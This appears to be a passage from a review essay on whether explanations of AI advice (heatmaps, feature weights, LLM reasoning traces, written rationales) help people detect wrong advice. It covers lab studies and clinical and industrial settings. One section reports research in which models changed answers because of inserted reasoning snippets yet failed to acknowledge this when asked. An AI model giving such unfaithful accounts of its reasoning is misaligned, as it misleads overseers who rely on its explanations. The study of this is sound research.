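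Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations made no difference to how often people followed wrong advice in easy mazes, but they made people follow it less often in harder ones. An explanation let people check the system's reasoning in a hard maze, when they would otherwise have had to solve the maze to check the answer. The reduction was larger when explanations were easier to follow. In another study, people followed wrong advice less often when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the final study, an explanation was worth more money to people when it was easier to understand or the maze was harder.

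These experiments showed that explanations don't inevitably lead to overreliance. They also support Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation should help people check the advice. However, few answers are as easy to check as a path through a maze. For example, people can't determine someone's age from a heatmap of the face, however carefully they study it.

People followed convincing arguments for wrong answers even though Bansal and colleagues paid them for each correct answer and offered a bonus for scoring above 90%. To check an argument about a law school question, participants would have had to work through most of the question themselves.

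By the same calculation, checking is worth only 1 cent of effort if the advice is right 98% of the time instead of 80%. It would then be sensible for people to stop checking unless it took almost no effort, but they would miss more of the remaining mistakes. When a mistake is very harmful, as with a missed melanoma, *v* is much larger and checking can be worthwhile even if the system is rarely wrong.

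### Comparing the explanation with one's own judgement

People often have only their own judgement to check advice against. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI system's help.

People overrode the system in three situations: when they already had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation showed the system relying on a factor they thought irrelevant or ignoring one they thought important, and when they recognised a kind of case they expected an AI system to handle badly.

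Explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to the system's advice didn't make people more accurate than they were without the system, and led them to rely on it too much. A feature weight shows how the model used someone's education, for instance, but not how much education should count. People had to decide that themselves, and reading the weights could interrupt them while they were still forming a view.

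Other explanations showed two similar past cases, with the system's prediction and the correct answer for each. With these, people followed wrong advice less often and were more accurate than either they or the system had been alone. If the system had been wrong about a very similar person, people had a direct reason to doubt its current advice. The examples also helped people who had no view of their own to form one.

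This agrees with the experiment on meals, where similar cases also helped people catch mistakes. But Chen and colleagues note that an earlier study by Wang and Yin found the opposite, that examples did less than feature weights to help people rely on AI appropriately. Researchers use the word "example" for quite different displays, and the result may depend on whether people can see the correct answer for each past case.

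The sample was also small and unusual. Almost three-quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. If Buçinca and colleagues are right that thinking aloud makes people engage more with explanations, the participants may have used the explanations more carefully than usual. The study is therefore better evidence of how people can use explanations than of how often they use them in those ways.

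### Better scrutiny and less of it

An explanation might help people examine advice but also make them feel they don't need to. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects in an experiment where 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers altered the data so the AI system was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the system's answer.

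The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one, then used a statistical model to relate this to people's questionnaire responses. People who saw explanations found the system's reasoning clearer. Among people who trusted the system's competence equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found its reasoning clearer adopted less wrong advice (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found its reasoning clearer also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both were associated with adopting more wrong advice (0.211 and 0.217). The three coefficients add up to 0.173, so overall, people who found the system's reasoning clearer adopted more wrong advice.

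Matschak and colleagues suggest that explanations make people feel less need to justify a decision, because the decision seems to belong partly to the system. This could help explain why earlier experiments so often found no overall change, but their evidence is weak. They randomly assigned the explanations but not people's feelings about the system. The correlation between receiving explanations and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200.

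People also answered the questionnaire after making all their decisions. Someone who had already switched to the system's answer several times might have rated it competent to justify those switches. Because people who found the system clear also tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.77), the effects of clarity and trust are hard to separate reliably.

In twelve decisions, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to a correct one only 0.6 times. Taking the advice therefore lowered their accuracy, as one might expect from a system no better than a coin toss.

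## Whether language models' reasoning helps people judge their answers

People have to interpret a heatmap or a table of feature weights before it makes sense to them, but a language model's explanations are ordinary sentences that usually read like a person's reasons. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* points out that developers of older systems had to win people's trust in software that didn't use their language, whereas language models produce fluent reasons whether or not their answers are correct. The main doubt is therefore now whether the explanation reflects what produced the answer, rather than whether people can understand it.

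A reasoning trace has some influence on the answer that follows it, so it is more than an after-the-fact justification. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted made-up snippets of reasoning into the traces of three models, which processed the snippets as if they had generated them. Across 45,000 samples, the snippets reliably changed the models' answers, but the models systematically failed to acknowledge this when asked. A model's later account of its answer can therefore leave out something that changed it.

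### Which steps mattered

Even when a trace influences the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example from a competition geometry problem. The trace reads "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both look like routine self-checks. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

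Du and colleagues measure a step's importance by its advantage, a concept from reinforcement learning. They cut the trace off just before the step, have the model complete it 50 times, and count how often it reaches the same final answer as the original trace. Then they do the same with the step included:

advantage = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, without it).

The check on point A therefore has an advantage of about 0.42. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it raises or lowers the probability by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of the steps in a small model's maths solutions met this standard.

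A step can be necessary even if it has no advantage. If a model always works out a certain sum correctly, writing down the result won't change its chances of getting the right answer, even though the answer depends on that result. Advantage shows which steps changed the model's chances, which matters to someone studying the model. Someone checking the solution needs the logically necessary steps, whatever their advantage.

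Du and colleagues also asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The best scored about a ninth of the estimated ceiling on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Models trained specifically for the task got about halfway to the ceiling when the solution was wrong, but only 10–20% of the way when it was right. The study didn't test people, who might do better, but they would have the same text and couldn't rerun the model 50 times.

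Some traces contain no consequential steps. When a small model judged whether people had behaved badly in everyday conflicts, 58% of its traces contained at least one such step. After the researchers added a hint about the answer to the prompt, only 15% did. In most of the hinted cases, the answer seems to have been largely settled before the reasoning began.

### Traces that train models and traces that people can follow

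Developers often improve a small model by training it on a larger model's reasoning traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the traces that are best for training are also the easiest for people to follow. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. The training text was one of four kinds: raw traces from DeepSeek R1 (an openly available reasoning model), summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, or short correct derivations that a program generated.

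Raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The researchers then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, to rate five examples.

| Rating (1 to 5) | Raw traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Correct derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
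| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People found the raw traces hardest to follow and the correct derivations easiest, although training on the derivations barely improved the models' accuracy. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the same average interpretability rating for raw traces (3.39 out of 5), so the two papers probably describe the same 100 people and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

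In the 2026 paper, correct traces led to correct final answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect traces didn't necessarily make a model's answers worse. If that held generally, a person could confirm every step in a trace and still know little about whether the answer was right. The models were small and trained on a single kind of question, so the finding may not hold for much stronger ones.

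The ratings measure how easy the text was to follow, and the raters did not have to judge whether an answer was correct. The questionnaire also used "faithfulness" mostly to mean agreement with the facts in the question, not with the model's workings.

Even so, the results suggest that developers don't have to show people the same text that helps the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already show summaries instead of the full traces. A summary is easier to read but further removed from whatever produced the answer.

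### Judging exam answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether any of these texts help people judge answers. The researchers recruited 125 high school graduates, expecting that they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants decided whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they were right.

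The researchers divided people into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and explanations, so only the full trace came from the system that gave the answer.

The researchers also calculated false trust, which is the share of the answers a group accepted that were in fact wrong.

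| What people saw | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the researchers' data, full traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as two-sided explanations did. The two tied on correct judgements, and the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted was 21.0 percentage points with full traces, 20.8 with two-sided explanations and 6.2 with the answer alone. People with full traces accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the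 wrong ones. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

The paper also states that only two-sided explanations brought false trust below the level of the answer-only group. In fact, the answer-only group had the highest false trust of all five. When half the answers are wrong,

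false trust = *w* / (*r* + *w*),

where *r* and *w* are the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers. The answer-only group accepted fewer wrong answers than the group with one-sided explanations, but it also accepted far fewer right ones, so wrong answers made up more of what it accepted. False trust can therefore fall while overreliance rises.

People did accept the fewest wrong answers with two-sided explanations, but how much that matters depends on how often the system is right. The researchers chose the problems so that half the answers would be wrong. If 90% had been right, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would have judged about 72% of answers correctly with full traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. Accepting every answer would have been correct 90% of the time. Two-sided explanations could still be the better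 choice where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

These results are tentative. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point difference in correct judgements between the answer-only group and the two best groups could easily be due to chance.

The arguments against an answer weren't always informative. In one example from the paper, R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but didn't point to any in the solution. The prompt asked for reasons against every answer, so the model supplied some even when nothing was wrong. Such arguments may be why people who said they knew the answer immediately judged less accurately with two-sided explanations (61.5% correct) than with the answer alone (80.0%), though there were few such judgements.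 People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged slightly more accurately with full traces (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%).

People were also poor judges of which text showed how the AI had reached its answer. They said one-sided explanations helped them understand how it did so 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for full traces, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations using only the question and the answer.

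When people found a full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. These figures imply that the answer was wrong 45% of the time when the trace seemed helpful and 56% of the time when it didn't. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, and people were right to take some notice of it. But they accepted most of the answers whose traces they found helpful, even though those answers were only slightly more likely than average to be right.

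### Summaries, full traces and favourite formats

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a larger experiment in which 559 people answered ten questions in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot that got half of them wrong. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. The third saw its full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer.

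| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they had answered correctly | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust (p = 0.011) but did not significantly change scores (p = 0.64). The comparison is fair because OpenAI's GPT-5 helped both groups.

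The lower scores with full traces are harder to interpret. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They selected questions on which the two models scored equally well, but one model's writing could still be clearer than the other's. Hiding the answer behind a button may also have affected the scores. The lower scores could therefore be due to the length of the traces, the different model, the button or some combination of these.

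Everyone overestimated their score, and people's estimates barely correlated with their actual scores (0.07 to 0.10). People shown full traces scored lowest but thought they had done about as well as the others. In their comments, 35.3% of them described taking their answers mainly from the chatbot, compared with 27.5% of people shown summaries. Working out their own answer first and then comparing it with the chatbot's reasoning was described by 20.8% of the full-trace group and 28.6% of the summary group. Some people found the full traces a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

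People may have had little reason to check the reasoning carefully, because the researchers promised them a bonus for estimating their score accurately, not for getting a high one. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. If so, many of these participants would have been better off not checking.

The layout of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, reaching the correct answer each time, then inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for errors and later chose the format they preferred.

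| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct solutions | Inserted error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller problems solved in turn | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority choice of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

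People were best at finding errors in plain steps, but the most popular format was a plan followed by a solution. Lim and colleagues see this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them. However, the plan won by only 13 votes to 11, and people chose plain steps most often when asked which format made errors easiest to detect. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise, because each person checked only one problem in each format and the gap between plain steps and the plan amounts to about three people.

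The evidence of a mismatch is stronger for the format that split a problem into smaller ones. Of 50 people, 16 chose it as the best for evaluating reasoning critically, more than chose any other format (6 chose plain steps), but it produced the most false alarms. Dividing a solution into labelled parts may make people feel they are examining it thoroughly while giving them more places to see errors that aren't there.

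Two differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Fernandes and colleagues, whose participants did worst with the most complete reasoning. The solutions that Lim and colleagues used averaged about four steps, so they were more like the summaries than the full traces. Their participants also had to find an error in the text, whereas people answering the law school questions had to find the right answer. Being good at finding errors in a trace helps people judge answers only if those errors tend to accompany wrong answers, and Bhambri and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that.

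### More persuasive explanations

A language model can also make an explanation more persuasive without adding any information. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone's income was above a certain level or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. These explanations always supported the model's actual prediction, unlike the deceptive ones that Danry and colleagues tested.

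People were about equally accurate with every kind of explanation and with none (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the predictions more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they read none (p = 0.03). But reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so the extra reliance didn't make them more accurate.

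The extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them overdone. People also took longest to decide after reading them, even though the researchers started timing only once the whole text had appeared.

These explanations could do little more than interpret facts already in the table. A student's absences and weekly study time aren't enough to tell whether the student passed, even when they are explained well. People had nothing new to check the prediction against, so Fok and Weld's theory would predict no gain in accuracy here.

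### A large gain on law school questions

Explanations helped much more in an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students each answered ten law school admission questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. The researchers paid the students for each correct answer. A quarter of the students saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw probabilities for each option, explanations by experts or explanations by ChatGPT-5.

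| What students saw | Correct answers | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With expert explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points over the prediction alone. About 16 of these points came from students following right predictions more often (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from correcting wrong ones more often (0.4 × 20). To correct a wrong prediction, students had to reject it and choose the right option from the remaining three, so the explanations did more than increase reliance on the AI. Only the group that saw the explanations beat the 60% that students could have scored by always following the AI.

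Cohen and colleagues found no such gain on visual puzzles in which people chose the missing piece of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. In a second experiment with 100 people, no kind of explanation or probability display produced significantly better results than the AI's answer alone.

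They suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. This is plausible but can't be the whole reason, because Fernandes and colleagues also used law school questions and a version of GPT-5, and their summaries made no difference to people's scores.

The content of the explanations may matter more. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about every answer option and how it related to the argument, not just a defence of the option it had chosen. If students read all of this text, they had some information about the right option even when the prediction was wrong.

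The expert explanations offer some support for this account. Cohen and colleagues took them from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where they had not improved people's decisions significantly beyond a confidence score. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, they also helped much less than ChatGPT-5's explanations, even though both explained verbal problems in words. Two-sided explanations, which also give people something other than a case for the chosen answer, led people to accept the fewest wrong answers on the engineering exam.

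Students also rated ChatGPT-5's explanations clearer than the experts' (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5), so the gain might have come partly from explanations that were easier to understand. That would more directly support the case for explanations that make sense to people, but the experiment can't separate the effect of clarity from the effect of covering the options. It also doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, since a sound comparison of the options could help students even if the model didn't use it to choose an answer.

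Part of the difference from Fernandes and colleagues' result could also come from how well people did without seeing the AI's reasoning. Cohen and colleagues' students who saw only predictions did worse than if they had always followed them, so they could have gained a lot just by trusting the AI more. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, the answer-only group already scored 61.8%, well above the 50% the chatbot scored alone. Payment for correct answers may also have made Cohen and colleagues' students read more carefully, although it produced no such gain in Bansal and colleagues' study.

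The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each group had only 20 students, and the figures for correcting wrong predictions depend on four questions. One or two explanations that gave away the right answer could have raised those figures considerably. The paper also reports the same test statistic (22.30) for accuracy and for corrected predictions, so at least one of them is probably a mistake.

A better test would give people the same questions and predictions, including many more than four wrong predictions. Some explanations would cover only the chosen option and others would cover every option, but all would be equally long and similarly clear. If people corrected more mistakes when the explanation covered every option, the gain would come from having alternatives to compare. If they did equally well with both kinds, the earlier result would more likely be due to clearer writing or the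 ten questions used.

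## What happens when professionals receive explained advice

Most of the experiments so far tested students or people recruited online, many of whom may not have known enough to judge an explanation. A dermatologist who reads "irregular pigment network" knows what one looks like and can check whether the mole has one. If explanations mainly help people with that kind of knowledge, professionals should gain more from them than laypeople, and experienced professionals should gain the most.

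### Melanoma explained in dermatologists' terms

The melanoma system that Chanda and colleagues built is a good test of this because dermatologists supplied the terms it uses. Fourteen dermatologists marked characteristics such as "grey patterns" on 3,611 images of moles. The system learned to detect these characteristics and diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two that indicate the disease. Its explanations named the characteristics and outlined them on the image, so they described what the diagnosis depended on.

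In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles in three rounds. They worked alone in the first, saw the system's diagnoses in the second, and in the third saw the second round's images again with both the diagnoses and the explanations. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas diagnosed correctly and the share of harmless moles diagnosed correctly.

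| | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding an explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). But the explanation made clinicians 12.25% more confident in their own diagnoses and increased their trust in the AI's diagnoses by 17.52%. Every clinician saw the explanations last, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the same mole twice.

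Clinicians also agreed with the system more often once they saw its reasons (p = 0.009). The increase was larger when its diagnosis was wrong than it was overall, but there were too few wrong diagnoses to rule out chance (p = 0.126).

Clinicians with more experience gained slightly more from the explanations, but the correlation across all 116 was only 0.2. The gain was larger among those who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifier. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy did better than any other group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and lost the most accuracy when they also saw explanations.

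Dermatologists often give different reasons for the same diagnosis, even when they use the same terms. Chanda and colleagues compared the characteristics that pairs of clinicians chose for the same mole, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The average overlap was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between the system and clinicians. An explanation in a profession's own terms can therefore still differ from the one a particular dermatologist would have given. For harmless moles, the system's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", and many clinicians disagreed with it.

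A second experiment found a gain in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 moles each, first with an improved system's diagnoses and then with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them (p = 0.013), equivalent to about half a mole more diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. However, 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

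The researchers offer several reasons why this experiment found a benefit and the earlier one didn't. The dermatologists only had to diagnose moles, without also rating their confidence and trust. The new system was more accurate (86.5% against 81%). It also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier system listed every characteristic it detected, including doubtful ones. A single characteristic that is probably correct is quicker to check than a list.

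Faithfulness probably doesn't explain the improvement. In the first system, the displayed characteristics determined the diagnosis. To make the second system more accurate, the researchers had it predict the diagnosis separately from the characteristics, so those it displayed no longer determined the diagnosis.

The dermatologists again saw the explanations last, on moles they had already diagnosed once. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered individual moles, but they could still have improved with practice. The eye tracking shows at least that they looked harder with explanations. Their eyes came to rest on an average of 16.7 points per image with explanations and 14.2 without when they agreed with the system, and 22.7 with and 19.6 without when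 they disagreed.

In the second experiment, experience was not linked to gain (a correlation of −0.08). It measured experience in years as a dermatologist, while the first had asked how often clinicians used dermoscopy and whether they were involved in research on it. Knowing the terms in the explanation may matter more than years of practice.

### Heatmaps that should have exposed a biased model

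In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps would alert clinicians to a model that was wrong for a strange reason. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible for each case.

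Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a model with a built-in bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For this model, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which has no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia.

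| Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not measurably protect clinicians from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues therefore can't rule out a useful effect, but even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians less accurate with the biased model than on their own.

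To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, work out that the model was responding to the patient's age, and then disregard the prediction and diagnose the patient from the other evidence. Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it is communicating. The clinicians knew that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but that knowledge was of little use unless they understood what the highlighting meant.

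The choice of model affected clinicians' accuracy far more than the heatmaps did. Without heatmaps, clinicians were about 14 points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one. This gives some support to the view that thorough testing matters more than explanation.

Heatmaps also added little in an experiment with specialists. According to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI system's predictions. Adding heatmaps to the predictions raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

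### Written explanations of chest X-rays

Written explanations might have served Jabbour's clinicians better than heatmaps. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice, such as "pneumonia", came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers doubled the pay of the most accurate fifth of participants to encourage care.

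The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports. It wrote each explanation after receiving the diagnosis, so it gave the kind of reason a radiologist would give for whichever diagnosis the system had made.

Across all the X-rays, people were about equally accurate in all four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. This difference didn't show in overall accuracy because written explanations also made people more willing to accept correct advice, even when the explanation contained errors.

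When people ranked the four versions of the system, the one with written explanations came first on average and the one with heatmaps came last, behind the version with no explanation. They also thought the heatmap version was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same model made every diagnosis. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 comparison, mentions the "white box paradox", the danger that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust in the system.

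Kayser and colleagues also had three experienced radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained. An accurate description of the X-ray can accompany a wrong diagnosis, because the same shadow may fit several conditions. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than when they saw no explanation. A doctor who checked such an explanation against the image would have found it mostly accurate.

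Explanations of wrong advice usually contained more errors, though, so their quality was a useful clue. People used this clue better when they saw the text and heatmap together. When the explanation's quality matched the correctness of the advice, they were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. The text named a finding and the heatmap showed where to look for it, which is probably easier to check than either by itself. Such matches and mismatches were more common in the experiment than they would be in practice, because the researchers selected X-rays to cover the full range of explanation quality evenly.

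### Circuit boards and lung lesions

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain, from an experiment with factory workers. In it, 48 Siemens employees in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison, as they would at work, and an AI's score from 0 to 100 for how likely the inspected board was to be sound. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the suspected defect was. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

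| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on every measure. Nearly three-quarters of those given heatmaps did better than the system's 95.6%. Workers with heatmaps took about five seconds per board, no longer than the others.

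Most of their gain still came from following correct advice. The system's published scores imply that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards. Heatmaps led the average worker to follow about 10 more correct predictions and overrule about 0.5 more wrong ones.

For the radiologists, the heatmaps increased agreement with the system whether or not it was right. They followed about 10 points more of the right predictions and 7 points more of the wrong ones, so they became only slightly better at telling the two apart. Their accuracy rose because the system was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. They found no more lesions than radiologists without heatmaps, but they raised fewer false alarms, about 10 each instead of 14. Senoner and colleagues describe heatmaps as helping experts to follow right advice and overrule wrong advice, and the second half of that holds only for the factory. (The figures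 for wrong predictions are imprecise, since each radiologist met only about five.)

The researchers also argue that the heatmap contains no more information than the score, because the same model produced both. That may be true of the model, but a worker with only the score has to search the whole board for a possible defect. The heatmap shows the worker where to look, and this extra advice could improve inspections even if nobody learned anything about how the model reached its score.

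The highlighted location also helps the worker much more than the radiologist. A worker can compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see that a component is missing. A radiologist still has to decide whether a faint shadow in the highlighted part of a lung is a lesion, and has no picture of the same patient's lung without a lesion to compare it with.

### Doctors and a sepsis alert they didn't understand

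People who use a system at work can learn how it behaves over months, while experiments last only an hour or so. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at an American hospital about an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. All had used the alert for at least six months.

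None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the model. Some believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done, but it combined learned patterns in a patient's history and condition. They didn't think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. The alert page offered a limited explanation, a list of the patient's measurements with stars beside the most important ones, but clinicians had little time to explore it.

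The clinicians trusted the system for other reasons. They had watched it respond to different kinds of patients, and colleagues or heads of department had recommended it. Some had seen how its developers tested it, and one emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests were similar to the ones arriving at the hospital. They could also ask questions of the team that installed it.

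For the individual patient, the clinicians went to the bedside. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one emergency physician said. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers had set the system to delay each alert until the patient showed a measurable sign of organ trouble. The delay reduced the advance warning the system could give, but it meant that a doctor who received an alert would find something to examine.

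The clinicians don't seem to have accepted the alerts blindly. Over two years at five hospitals, they recorded a judgement on 89% of 31,591 alerts, and 38% of the alerts they judged were for confirmed sepsis. But the interviews only help explain why people were willing to use the system, and don't show whether they were right about which alerts were false. The hospital had also adopted the system with unusual enthusiasm, and Henry had helped to develop the risk score behind it.

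### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

More direct evidence about wrong advice comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score for the family, which a model calculates from public records. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the displayed scores to differ from those the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether people can recognise and override wrong advice.

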